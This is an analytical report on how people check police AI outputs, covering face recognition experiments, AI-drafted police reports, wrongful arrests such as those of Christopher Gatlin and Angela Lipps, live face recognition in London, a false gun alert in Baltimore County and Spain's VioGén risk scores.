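Face recognition changes the purpose of body cameras more radically, because the camera then identifies the people in front of the officer. In 2019 Axon's ethics board advised against adding it, partly because the technology was not reliable enough, and the company agreed to hold off. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Alberta, began testing it on Axon cameras worn by about 50 officers. The software compared faces with a watch list of roughly 7,000 people, including people police had flagged as violent and people with serious outstanding warrants.

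The officers in Edmonton received no alerts during the test, and staff checked the matches afterwards. This let the force look for errors before anyone acted on a match. It also left the hardest part of using the system untested, because an officer who gets a live alert may have only seconds to decide whether the person is dangerous or the software is wrong. It is unclear whether the force has since moved to live alerts.

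The idea still has supporters in the United States. In the R Street Institute's *How Sheriffs Can Get Body Camera AI Right* (November 2026), Logan Seacrest imagines a deputy at a crowded county fair hearing a voice point out a possible match for a missing 15-year-old girl. Few people would object to finding her. The NACDL, the US association of criminal defence lawyers, has recommended prohibiting the use of any biometric technology with body cameras, which would also rule out the search for the missing girl. A narrower rule could allow that search, but it would have to stop police from later adding other people to the list, and the department would usually decide who goes on it.

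## Experiments on people who check AI output

In Edmonton, staff checked the face recognition matches afterwards, when no officer had to act on them. Psychologists have tested how well people do this kind of check, mostly with one basic design. Participants judge some cases alone and others with a machine's answer shown to them. The researchers know the correct answer in every case and deliberately make some of the machine's answers wrong, then count how often participants reject the wrong ones. They also have to count how often participants reject correct answers, because someone who rejected everything would catch every error but also reject every correct answer.

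Automation bias appears as a gap in accuracy between judging alone and judging after seeing the AI's answer. If people judge certain pairs of faces correctly 70% of the time on their own, but only 40% of the time after seeing a wrong answer, that answer has lowered their accuracy by 30 percentage points.

### Matching faces with a machine's answer

For example, in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 78 pairs of faces to 129 US adults recruited online. Participants saw each pair for two, five or ten seconds and decided whether it showed one person or two. They then saw the answer of a simulated face recognition system, which they knew was right 92.3% of the time, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9%.

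The system was wrong about six pairs, so the participants had 774 chances in total to catch an error. In 138 of those cases, a participant switched from the correct answer to the system's wrong one. Participants did this in 33% of the cases where they had described their first answer as a guess, and in 7% of those where they had felt definite.

Anyone who accepted every answer would have scored 92.3%, so these checkers did worse than the system alone. That comparison is a little unfair to human checks in policing, where a false match can put an innocent person in a cell and a missed match usually means only a lost lead. The task was also harder than a detective's in one way, because the photographs disappeared before the system's answer came up.

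### Scores and background facts attached at random

A police search usually returns a list of candidates, often with extra information about each. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, tested the effect of that information. Their 149 participants, all members of the US public, compared a surveillance image of a criminal with three candidates. All the candidates were presumably innocent lookalikes, so the right answer was always "none of them".

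In one task, each candidate had a randomly assigned confidence score of 98, 90 or 84. Participants thought the man with the 98 looked more like the robber, rating his similarity 4.21 on a seven-point scale, against 3.20 for the man with the 84. But they were no more likely to accuse him. Of the 110 who picked somebody, 34.5% chose the man with the 98, 31.8% the man with the 90 and 33.6% the man with the 84.

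In the other task, the random information was biographical. One candidate had convictions for similar crimes, one had served in the Coast Guard, and one could not have committed the crime because he was in prison when it took place. Of the 84 people who picked somebody, 51% chose the man with the convictions and 26% chose the man who was in prison at the time.

Some participants were evidently not reading very carefully, as only 21 of the 149 did well enough on an attention check to meet the researchers' original standard. The researchers kept everyone in rather than change the rule afterwards. Stewart and Kukucka conclude that both the scores and the facts impeded the searches. This is too strong a conclusion about the scores, because they changed how similar the faces looked to people but not whom people accused, although with 110 people a difference of several percentage points could have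 gone unnoticed. The experiment also can't show that facts are more harmful than scores, because the faces were all White in the task with scores and all Black in the task with facts.

When none of the three men was the right one, 74% of people still accused one of them in the first task and 57% did in the second, which is perhaps the more worrying result.

Scores had no clear effect in an Italian experiment either. In *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026) had 180 untrained people search lists of 50 faces, laid out like the system that Italian police use. Some participants saw a similarity percentage for each face, some saw it with an instruction to ignore it, and some saw none. Overall, accuracy did not differ significantly between the three groups. But the percentages came from a real algorithm rather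 than a random draw, so the experiment reveals little about the effect of misleading ones.

The layout of the faces mattered more. When the list contained no match, people wrongly picked somebody 28% of the time if the faces appeared in a grid, but about 40% of the time if they appeared singly or four to a screen. Police could change the layout at almost no cost, though it would be sensible to repeat the experiment with detectives first.

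### Better algorithms leave harder errors

A face recognition system calls two images a match when their similarity score exceeds a threshold. A stricter threshold produces fewer false matches, but the ones that remain are the closest lookalikes. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) measured how much harder this makes the reviewer's job. They showed 801 untrained volunteers pairs of different people that four commercial algorithms would have wrongly matched, along with some true matches. The volunteers did not see the algorithms' answers, so the results reflect their ability to compare faces, not automation bias.

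The volunteers accepted 8.5% of the false matches from the loosest settings and 21% of those from the strictest. At the strictest settings, the share they accepted also varied nearly twofold between algorithms of similar accuracy. A police force that compares products only by their error rates could therefore buy one whose errors are unusually hard for its staff to notice.

Stricter settings are still worth having. If a force makes a million comparisons between different people, a setting that wrongly matches one pair in 1,000 would produce 1,000 false matches, and reviewers like these would accept roughly 90. A setting that wrongly matches one in 100,000 would produce ten, and they would accept about two. Reviewers catch a smaller share of the false matches at the strict setting because the algorithm has already removed the easy errors.

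These were well-lit, front-facing photographs. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) reports that with low-resolution faces, which are common in surveillance video, human ability may limit the accuracy of the whole system. Errors are much rarer in practice than in experiments, and people are worse at spotting rare errors. *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, 2024) reports that a face recognition aid can help people notice rare mismatches but can also bias them.

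### What training changes

All the participants in the studies above were members of the public or students. An older study, *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015), compared untrained people with passport officers who used such software in their daily work. Participants saw lists of eight faces that real software had selected from a database of Australian passports, and half the lists contained the person in question. The untrained people answered correctly 47.6% of the time and the officers 48.1%. Officers with more years in the job did no better than newer ones.

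Seven specialist examiners, who had much more training and spent much of their day comparing faces, scored 69.1%. They missed as many true matches as everyone else but picked fewer wrong faces, which matters more for avoiding a false arrest. Training may not fully explain their score, since people who are good at the task may be more likely to become examiners. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* reports that seven "super-recognisers", people with exceptional natural ability, scored 76% on this test. A force might therefore gain as much by testing its staff and choosing the best as by training everyone.

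Expertise does not reliably protect against bias. Stewart and Kukucka describe a 2012 study in which researchers shuffled a fingerprint system's lists of possible matches before giving them to examiners. The examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match. Most police users have less training than fingerprint examiners. Stewart and Kukucka also cite a US government audit, which found that only 5% of FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training in it.

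### What a second reviewer adds

A common way to catch human error is to have two people check. This helps less when the second person makes the same mistakes as the first.

Suppose software returns 1,000 candidate lists, and 100 of them contain no true match, so any lead from those 100 is wrong. A reviewer who rejects 60% of the wrong leads stops 60 and passes 40. In general, with two reviewers,

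wrong leads left = 100 × (1 − d₁) × (1 − d₂)

where d₁ is the share of wrong leads that the first reviewer rejects, and d₂ is the share that the second rejects among those the first has passed. If the second reviewer is equally good and truly independent, d₂ is also 0.6, and only 16 wrong leads remain.

Real reviewers rarely achieve this, even if they never speak to each other, because some wrong candidates would fool almost anyone. Suppose 25 of the 100 are lookalikes that both reviewers pass, and each reviewer rejects 80% of the other 75. The first reviewer passes the 25 lookalikes and 15 easier cases, 40 in total. The second then rejects 12 of those 15, which leaves 28.

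Telling the second reviewer what the first decided makes the check less reliable. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) showed 376 volunteers an earlier decision about each pair of faces and asked them to rate how similar the faces were. The earlier decision biased the ratings, and *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* notes that this happened even when the decision was attributed to another person instead of a computer. If, hypothetically, a colleague's approval led the second reviewer to reject only 10% of the 40 remaining wrong leads, 36 would survive.

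| Second review | Wrong leads the second reviewer stops | Wrong leads left |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40 |
| Fully independent | 24 | 16 |
| Separate, but some faces fool everyone | 12 | 28 |
| Knows that a colleague approved | 4 | 36 |

The force also loses some correct leads when it adds a second reviewer. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of the 900 correct leads, one reviewer passes 810, and two independent reviewers who must both accept a lead pass 729. The volunteers in the study by Edakoth and colleagues rejected a third of true matches, so two of them would pass about 400.

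Two members of the New York court monitor's team already review each stop independently. A sergeant reviewing the same stop starts with the officer's written account, so the sergeant's review is closer to the last row of the table.

Stewart and Kukucka suggest similar safeguards for face recognition. The software could hide its scores and shuffle the candidates until the reviewer has recorded a judgement, then log any change the reviewer makes after seeing the scores. They also suggest adding faces of people known to be innocent, such as lookalikes who had died before the crime. A force ordinarily has no quick way to learn that a reviewer has picked the wrong person, but it would know at once if the reviewer picked one of these faces.

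### Risk scores

Courts have used algorithms to estimate whether a defendant will miss a hearing or be arrested again if released before trial. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked online participants to make these predictions with and without an algorithm's help. Even with its help, participants did worse than the algorithm alone, and they could not judge the accuracy of its predictions or their own. Seeing its predictions also led them to raise their risk estimates for Black defendants and lower them for White defendants.

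Green and Chen followed this with an experiment on 2,140 lay people, published in 2021. The risk score changed both people's forecasts and how much weight they gave to risk when deciding whether to release someone. A score could therefore make predictions more accurate without improving decisions.

Evidence from a real court is rather different. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed a trial that randomly decided whether a judge received a risk assessment. The assessment did not significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's bail decisions, but replacing the judge with the algorithm would have made those decisions worse. Judges have experience and hear facts that online participants never see, so results from the public may not apply to professionals, although the passport officers did no better than students.

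### How body camera audio becomes a police report

Some officers now check text that AI has written in their name. *No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) describes how this works with Draft One, the Axon product that the Royal Canadian Mounted Police are testing. The software transcribes the audio from a body camera, and the officer enters a few details, such as the type of crime, its seriousness and whether there was an arrest. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, then turns all this into a narrative that covers the background, what the officer and suspect did, and the grounds for suspicion.

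The officer has to fill in missing information, correct the draft and approve it. In doing so, he acknowledges that AI produced the first version and confirms under oath that the report is accurate. A department can also require the officer to write a minimum amount himself.

Axon's software can insert deliberate errors for the officer to find, as psychologists do in experiments. This should catch an officer who approves a draft without reading it, but it is less clear that it would catch one who reads too quickly to notice a missing "not", especially if the planted errors are obvious.

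Police reports matter because prosecutors and judges rely on them long before anyone testifies. *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* (Ferguson, 2025) points out that a police report is often the only official record of an incident. The police report can influence whether a judge detains someone before trial and what plea bargain a prosecutor offers.

A draft based on audio omits whatever nobody mentioned. The digital rights group EFF quotes a deputy police chief in Anchorage, Alaska, who made the same point about things officers saw but didn't say. Police in Manchester, New Hampshire, dealt with this by training officers to describe aloud what they saw and did. Speech recognition can also attribute words to the wrong person, as the systems in Mustafa and Husain's tests often did.

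Background noise causes other problems. In Heber City, Utah, an AI-written report said a police officer had turned into a frog, because the software treated dialogue from *The Princess and the Frog*, which was playing in the room, as part of the incident. A sergeant quoted by Techdirt said this taught the department "the importance of correcting these AI-generated reports". Nobody was likely to miss that error before signing the report, but a line of film dialogue that sounded like a threat from the suspect would be much harder to spot.

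AI drafting also complicates the dispute over whether officers should watch their footage before writing their reports. An officer who starts from an AI draft has read an account based on the recording before giving his own. A department that wants an independent record of what the officer remembers would need to get it before the software produces a draft.

### Whether it saves time

The software's main selling point is that it saves time. In Police Magazine, a sergeant in Fort Collins, Colorado, reported an 82% fall in time spent writing reports and said that the drafts included statements officers could easily have missed. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, gives the department's averages as eight minutes with Draft One and 23 without it, which would be a smaller but still large fall of 65%. Police in Campbell, California, said that the software had saved them about 50 hours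 in a month. *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025), a paper by the developers of another drafting system, reports pilots with 326 police agencies and describes early feedback as promising.

Adams and colleagues tested the claim in a pre-registered randomised trial in Manchester in 2024. They gave Draft One to 42 patrol officers, while 43 others wrote reports as usual, and measured the time from opening each report to submitting it. Across 755 reports, the software made no significant difference to that time.

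The main estimate is a saving of 30 minutes per report, but it is imprecise, with a confidence interval from about 107 minutes saved to 48 minutes lost. The researchers planned the trial on the assumption that report times would have a standard deviation of 47 minutes. The actual figure within officers was 519 minutes, presumably because some reports sat open for hours or days. The trial was therefore underpowered for this analysis, although the researchers describe it as well powered.

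The other analyses are more convincing. Without the 5% of reports that took longest, officers using the software took 2.9 minutes longer, with an interval from four minutes faster to ten minutes slower. Dropping reports because they took a long time could introduce bias, but an analysis on a logarithmic scale kept all of them and found an effect between 20% less time and 20% more. A comparison using a full year of reports also detected no effect. The trial therefore gives good evidence against an 82% time saving on whole reports, at least in Manchester.

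Officers may still have written the narrative faster. Much of the work on a police report is entering details about each witness, suspect and piece of property, which Draft One did not do. Fort Collins may have timed only the narrative, which would explain much of the disagreement. Newer language models may write better drafts than the GPT-4 model used in the trial, but they would not shorten the data entry. Anchorage's police also concluded that the software saved no time, according to EFF.

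### Whether supervisors notice the difference

Another argument for the software is that it produces better reports. Axon had reviewers compare 59 narratives written with Draft One and 59 written by officers alone, without knowing which were which. According to Adams and colleagues' summary, the company found that the Draft One narratives had better terminology and coherence, and were similar in completeness, neutrality and objectivity. But Axon did not randomly assign incidents to the two groups, so officers may have used the software for incidents that were easier to write up.

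In a newer experiment, Adams and others recruited 92 experienced police reviewers, all sergeants or above, to judge 80 reports from a randomised trial. The ACLU says that 20 of these had been drafted with Draft One. The reviewers did no better than chance at guessing which reports involved AI. They rated the AI-assisted reports significantly lower for accuracy, but approved about 22% of reports in each group.

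The lower accuracy rating is only modest evidence of a real difference. Reviewers rated six qualities, and the p-value of 0.038 for accuracy would not be significant after a strict correction for six tests. They rated AI-assisted reports lower on all six, but someone who dislikes a report will probably mark it down on several qualities at once.

The approval rates matter more for oversight. Reviewers also rated the AI-assisted reports as less complete, as one would expect of drafts based only on audio, but approved them just as often. A sergeant who reads a report without watching the video can tell that it is vague but not what it leaves out. This sergeant would again be near the bottom of the table of second reviews, because he knows that an officer has already sworn the report is accurate.

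### What happens to the first draft

Nobody outside Axon seems to have good figures on how much officers change the drafts. The obvious method is to compare each draft with the signed report, but in *Axon's Draft One is Designed to Defy Transparency* (2025), EFF reported that the software did not keep the original draft. An Axon product manager had said this was deliberate, to avoid "disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors.

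If a signed report contains a false sentence, the AI draft would show whether the software wrote it and the officer missed it, or the officer added it himself. The body camera recording can show only that the sentence is false. Axon's choice not to keep drafts is still defensible, because the recording exists and is better evidence than any draft, and officers have never had to keep every rough version of a report. But an officer's own rough version comes from his memory, while an AI draft may contain statements that he never made or believed.

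A useful audit trail would therefore keep the transcript, the first draft and each later edit, with its author and time. California has since required its police to keep the first draft. With these records, a department could sample reports at random, compare the drafts with the video, and count how many errors officers had corrected before signing. This would measure the same thing as the laboratory experiments, but with real officers and mistakes.

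Many departments would struggle to do this alone. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* notes that about three quarters of US police agencies have fewer than 25 officers, and so have very few technical staff. These agencies will probably keep only the records that the vendor's software keeps by default.

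## Records of police AI in use with a human check

Police keep few records of what their AI systems produce and what officers then change, so most evidence about daily use comes from lawsuits, journalists and inquiries into mistakes. These sources describe failures in detail but rarely show how many outputs someone checked and rejected.

### From a candidate list to an arrest

To identify a suspect, a detective usually starts with a still from surveillance video. Facial recognition software compares it with a database, which may hold mugshots, driving licence photographs or, in Clearview AI's case, billions of pictures scraped from the internet. Someone picks a face from the software's list of candidates. The detective is then supposed to look for evidence that does not depend on the face, such as fingerprints or phone location data, before asking a prosecutor and a judge to approve an arrest.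 The process nominally includes several human checks, but the prosecutor and judge mostly see what the detective has chosen to write down.

The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) describes a case in which the human check failed. Two men beat a security guard on a train platform near St. Louis, and face recognition software picked out Christopher Gatlin from a blurry image of a man in a hood and surgical mask. Eight months after the attack, detectives showed the guard photographs of six men, including Gatlin. The guard had a brain injury and said he remembered very little. He put Gatlin's photograph on the discard pile and pointed to another man, but a detective kept prompting him until he chose Gatlin. Police had no other evidence against Gatlin.

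Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor while on conditional release. An officer's body camera had recorded the identification session. A police report mentioned the video, but the prosecutor learned of it only when an officer brought it up in a deposition months after the arrest. A judge watched it in February 2024 and ruled that the identification could not be used. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next month.

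Even a properly run photo line-up is weak confirmation of a match. The software selects people who look like the culprit, so a witness who picks the same person may only be noticing the same resemblance. In that case, police don't have a second, independent piece of evidence, even though they appear to.

### Whether departments follow their own rules

Many departments tell officers to treat a face recognition match as a lead and find other evidence before making an arrest. The Post's reporters identified 75 departments that use face recognition, and 40 shared records of cases that had led to arrests. Seventeen of those departments gave too little detail to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. Fifteen of the remaining 23 had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime, in most cases against the department's own policy.

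Most of the departments whose records reporters could check had broken the rule. One uncorroborated arrest was enough to put a department among the 15, so the result does not mean that about two thirds of arrests after face recognition lacked corroboration. The departments that shared usable records may also differ from the rest.

Some officials don't think an officer's own comparison of the photographs needs much support. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested people in four cases without independent corroboration, and the local prosecutor told the Post that officers should be able to use common sense. One of the four defendants pleaded guilty to theft, so the software may well have found the right person in that case. But the experiments on face matching give good reason to doubt that common sense is enough, particularly when the software has already suggested a match.

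A specialist's review can also give police false confidence. In Michigan, a trained state examiner picked Robert Williams from hundreds of possible matches to a man filmed stealing watches. Detroit police relied partly on her finding when they wrongly arrested him. The state police told the Post that they rely on investigators to corroborate such leads, so each agency was to some extent counting on the other. Detroit later paid Williams $300,000 and agreed to require independent evidence before officers seek a warrant.

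Detectives can also find contrary evidence and leave it out of a warrant application. Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, obtained a warrant for Robert Dillon, who lived in Fort Myers, over an incident at a McDonald's. ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that the application did not mention that the image was of poor quality, or that licence plate reader results indicated his vehicles had not been in the county around that time. If these claims, which come from one side of a lawsuit, are true, the judge had no way to perform the check that the law requires.

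### The arrest of Angela Lipps

The case of Angela Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother, is unusually well documented because a local newsroom obtained the police file and the police chief later explained some of the errors. In April and May 2025, a woman used a fake US Army ID to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars from banks in and around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo were investigating a similar fraud. They ran the photograph from a fake ID through Clearview AI, which returned Lipps as a possible match.

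| Who looked at the lead | What they had | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| West Fargo police | The Clearview result | Shared it with Fargo at Fargo's request, but found too little evidence to charge anyone themselves |
| Fargo detective | The lead, surveillance images, and Lipps's social media and licence photographs | Wrote that she appeared to be the suspect |
| State's attorney's office | The detective's case | Reviewed it before charges went ahead |
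| Judge | The warrant application | Signed a warrant on July 1, with nationwide extradition |

US Marshals arrested Lipps on July 14 while she was looking after four children. According to InForum's *AI error jails innocent grandmother for months in Fargo fraud case* (2026), the detective had based his conclusion on her facial features, body type, and hairstyle and colour. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) reports that Lipps says in her lawsuit that she differed from the woman on the surveillance video in build, facial features and tattoos.

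The detective did look, and he had more to look at than many participants in the experiments. But when he compared her with the suspect, he already knew that software had connected them. He also wrongly assumed that West Fargo had sent in the surveillance photographs along with the ID, according to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026). The chief, Dave Zibolski, pointed out that the face on a fake ID may not belong to the person carrying it.

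The software may therefore not have made an error. It is unclear whose face was on the card. If the fraudster used a stolen picture of Lipps, Clearview matched the photograph correctly, and the police were wrong to conclude that Lipps committed the fraud. The Post found a similar problem in Miami, where software correctly identified Jason Vernau as a customer in a bank's surveillance video, but the bank had sent police the wrong clip. A more accurate algorithm would not have helped Vernau and might not have helped Lipps, because someone still needed to check whether the match tied them to the crime.

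Lipps's bank records eventually showed what the earlier checks had not, that she was depositing Social Security cheques and buying cigarettes and pizza in Tennessee, more than 1,200 miles away, around the times of the fraud. Police first interviewed her on December 19, after she had spent 158 days in custody. The detective, the prosecutor and the judge agreed to dismiss the charges four days later, and she left jail on Christmas Eve.

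Face recognition explains only part of that delay. Lipps spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail before officers collected her, and ABC News reports that Tennessee was meanwhile dealing with alleged violations of her probation in an unrelated case. *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman* reports that Fargo police said they could not determine whether the probation matter or a fight over extradition had kept her there. Her lawyers replied that they had seen an email telling North Dakota officials about her arrest on the day it happened. A North Dakota court then set bail at $100,000, which she could not pay.

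Fargo police initially defended the investigation. In March 2026, Police Chief Dave Zibolski learned that nobody had sent the surveillance photographs to the state's intelligence centre, which has staff trained in face recognition, and submitted them himself. The centre identified other potential suspects. According to KFGO's *Fargo Police Chief Dave Zibolski gives update on Angela Lipps investigation* (2026), he had found no sign of malicious conduct and thought the cause might be a lack of knowledge or an oversight.

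Lipps is suing the city and the detective for $10 million. Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026) reports that Fargo denies her allegations and has asked a federal court to dismiss the case. Police had not ruled out charging her again. In a statement to A&E's *AI Sent an Innocent Grandma to Jail for 5 Months* (2026), the interim chief conceded only that the initial investigation "could have been more complete".

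### What Fargo changed

Fargo Police Department's *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026), a policy issued the day after the chief's apology, addresses several of these mistakes. A supervisor must approve a search before an officer requests it, and officers should submit every image of the suspect from the incident. They may use only approved intelligence centres, so a detective can no longer use another police department's software. Before a case goes to a prosecutor, the supervisor must review it again and confirm that independent evidence supports the match.

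The second review, by a supervisor, is the most useful addition. In Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026), Zibolski said a supervisor might have suggested other steps before the case reached the prosecutor. But the supervisor already knows the detective's conclusion, so the review is not an independent check. The policy also counts a review of open social media accounts as a way to substantiate an identity, and the detective had already looked at Lipps's accounts. A supervisor could accept that as corroboration and approve much the same case again, but probably would not after asking where the suspect was on the day of the crime.

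A ban on asking other departments to run searches also works only if officers obey it. In Austin and San Francisco, which restricted face recognition, police repeatedly got neighbouring agencies to run searches for them, according to the Post's summary in Online Journalism Awards' *Arrested by AI*.

### Live face recognition in London

Live face recognition compares the faces of people passing cameras in a public place with a watch list and sends officers an alert within seconds. An officer compares the two images and decides whether to approach the person. The officer has far less time than a detective does, but can ask the person for identification before making an arrest.

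Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six of the Metropolitan Police's early trials in London for an independent report published in 2019. They counted 42 alerts that officers could assess. Officers rejected 16 as not credible and decided to act on 26, but lost four people in the crowd. Of the 22 people they stopped, 14 had been wrongly matched to the watch list and eight correctly matched.

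If all 16 rejected alerts were wrong, officers caught 16 of at least 30 errors, or at most about 53%. The check therefore kept police from approaching up to 16 people by mistake, but still allowed 14 mistaken stops. Fussey and Murray described a presumption among officers in favour of intervening. That is understandable when a wanted person may be about to disappear into a station and checking seems to require only a short conversation.

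The technology has since become much more accurate. In the year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police reported about 3.1 million faces scanned, 2,077 alerts, ten false alerts and 962 arrests. That is one false alert for about every 315,000 faces, or one for every 208 alerts. The rate per alert matters more for oversight because an officer sees only the alerts. An officer who believed every alert would be right more than 99% of the time and would get little practice at recognising false ones.

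Eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people. Ten cases are too few to estimate how much error rates differ between groups, but that is a reason to keep testing rather than assume there is no difference. The 962 arrests are also a poor measure of accuracy, because an alert can be correct without leading to an arrest, for example when police are checking that a convicted offender is obeying court conditions.

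### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

In October 2025, police in Baltimore County, Maryland, handcuffed a student after software apparently mistook his bag of Doritos for a gun. The official timeline shows that reviewers had already rejected the alert.

The county's schools use Omnilert, software that searches security camera footage for objects resembling firearms. Omnilert's own staff review alerts above a set threshold before passing them to a school, according to Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?* The school system's safety specialists then validate or cancel each one, and are supposed to call the police only if they validate it. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the sequence at Kenwood High School on the evening of October 20:

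| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 | Omnilert sends the alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a school safety facilitator with the county police cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 | Police arrive, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

The principal had also received the alert, which the system sends to other staff to keep them informed. Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated why the principal missed the cancellation. The Baltimore Banner reports that the principal opened a link in a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image. Investigators said that zooming in on a phone could make someone miss the text cancelling the alert. The principal noticed the cancellation only after police had reported that the grounds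 were clear.

People examined the alert and recognised the system's error within two minutes, but they did not stop the police response. Cancelling the alert ended the official process but left the picture on the principal's phone. When the school officer phoned the precinct, the doubtful image became a report of an armed person. Officers went to the school even though ten of the 15 people who received the alert worked for the police department and one of its staff had helped to cancel it.

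Taki Allen, the student holding the bag, was waiting with friends for a ride home from football practice. A lawsuit that he and three other teenagers filed in November 2026 alleges that officers arrived with guns drawn and ordered them to their knees. WMAR reports that, after the search, several officers looked at the picture and concluded that the object looked more like a bag than a weapon. The reviewers had reached the same conclusion, but the officers did so about 20 minutes too late.

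The superintendent said that the program "did what it was supposed to do", which is a fair description of the reviewers' work but not of the procedure around them. The inspector general recommended reconsidering how many people receive alerts, using Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and training staff and police twice a year. Officials said that principals had received in-person training before the system went live, but investigators could not confirm this because there were no attendance records. The Lawyers' Committee's *Omnilert Litigation* says the students want a court to bar the county from using such software until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts and communicating cancellations.

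The investigation also found that the software had not shown bias and had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand. Allen's grandfather still believes that race played a part, and asked whether the principal would have called the police about White students. According to the Banner, the software does not consider race, but software that ignores race can still make more mistakes with dark skin or in poor light. Error rates from many alerts would be needed to settle the question, because a finding about one alert is not enough.

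Thousands of alerts had gone to staff since 2023, and fewer than 1% required anyone to notify the police. If reviewers cancelled the rest, they prevented many needless police visits. But these figures don't rule out that reviewers became so used to false alarms that they would dismiss a real gun. A few weeks after the Kenwood incident, another Omnilert alert sent police to Parkville High School, where they moved students and searched the building but found no weapon, according to WMAR's *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*. It is unclear whether a reviewer had validated that alert.

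### Spain's risk scores for domestic violence

Police in Spain have used a system called VioGén since 2007 to estimate the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. An officer answers standard questions about the case, based largely on what the woman reports, and the system returns a risk level. The level helps determine how much police protection she gets, from occasional contact to close guarding.

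The officer who filled in the form also checks the result. Officers can raise the score but can't lower it. This limit makes sense because wrongly lowering a score could leave a woman without protection, while wrongly raising it mostly takes up police time. In a 2022 external audit, the Spanish organisation Eticas reported that officers left the automatic score unchanged in 95% of cases.

That figure, often taken as evidence of blind trust in the algorithm, must partly reflect agreement and may include officers who thought the score was too high but could not lower it. The score is also based on the officer's own answers, so an officer who disagreed could go back and change an answer, which would not count as an override.

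The New York Times reported in 2024 on Lobna Hemid, whose husband killed her weeks after VioGén had rated her risk as low. It also cited a judicial review of 98 killings of women, 55 of whom the system had rated at low or negligible risk. That count is alarming, but it does not show that the scores are worthless. Most women in the system receive one of the lower ratings, so many killings would occur in those groups even if each woman's risk there were much smaller. A better test would compare the rate of serious violence at each risk level.

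Even that test has a problem, because the score can change the outcome. If an officer raises the risk level and the man never attacks again, the extra protection may have worked or may have been unnecessary. The second version of VioGén, introduced in 2025, removed the lowest category, so the minimum rating is now low risk. This should stop officers from accepting a score that treats a woman as facing no appreciable danger, but it does not help them spot a low score that should be high.

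### What an override rate can show

The share of outputs that checkers reject varies enormously between these systems.

| System | Share that checkers rejected or changed |
|---|---|
| London trials observed by Fussey and Murray | 16 of 42 alerts, or 38% |
| Baltimore County's gun alerts | Over 99%, if staff cancelled every alert that did not go to the police |
| VioGén | About 5%, all of them increases |
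| US face recognition searches | Unknown |

These rates do not rank the checkers. Baltimore County's reviewers rejected almost everything because guns are rare and false alarms are common, whereas a London officer in 2025 had very few errors to reject. If e is the share of outputs that are wrong, d the share of wrong outputs that the checker rejects, and f the share of correct outputs that the checker rejects by mistake, then

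override rate = e × d + (1 − e) × f

Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs and officers override 50 of them. The same 5% rate could come from any of these situations:

| Invented situation | Wrong outputs | Wrong outputs rejected | Correct outputs rejected | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate system, careful checkers | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Inaccurate system, deferential checkers | 200 | 50 | 0 | 150 |
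| Inaccurate system, overrides no better than chance | 200 | 10 | 40 | 190 |

To tell them apart, someone has to check how many accepted outputs were wrong. A force could give a random sample of accepted and rejected outputs to reviewers who don't know what the system or the first officer decided. If the sample included 400 accepted outputs and the error rate was near 5%, the margin of error would be about two percentage points. New York's court monitor does something similar with police stops, and its reviews showed that supervisors were missing most of the unlawful ones.

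Forces could also learn something from data that is easier to collect. If a force assigns cases at random and one officer overrides 1% of scores while another overrides 15%, at least one of them is probably judging badly. Very short review times would suggest that officers are deferring to the AI, though an experienced officer may also reject an obvious error in seconds. Planting errors, as Axon's report-writing software can do, would test officers' checks more directly.

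### The errors that surface

Nate Wessler, an ACLU lawyer who represented Robert Williams, told A&E in 2026 that at least 14 people in the United States are known to have been wrongly arrested after face recognition searches. He thinks the true number is far higher because police often don't tell defence lawyers or judges that they used the software. The complaint against Gatlin, for example, said only that he "has been identified". In early 2025, according to the Post, only seven states had a law explicitly requiring disclosure.

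There is also no good total to compare with the 14. The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024) drew on records of more than 1,000 investigations in 15 states and found that software had connected hundreds of arrested people to crimes. The 14 come from the whole country, but the records come only from departments that shared them, so dividing 14 by those hundreds would not give an error rate.

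The known cases are probably not typical either. Lipps could prove where she was because she had paid by card. Gatlin could not say for certain where he had been eight months earlier, and might still have a conviction if his lawyer had not challenged the line-up. Someone with no alibi and a less persistent lawyer may plead guilty, and nobody would then count the case as a mistake.

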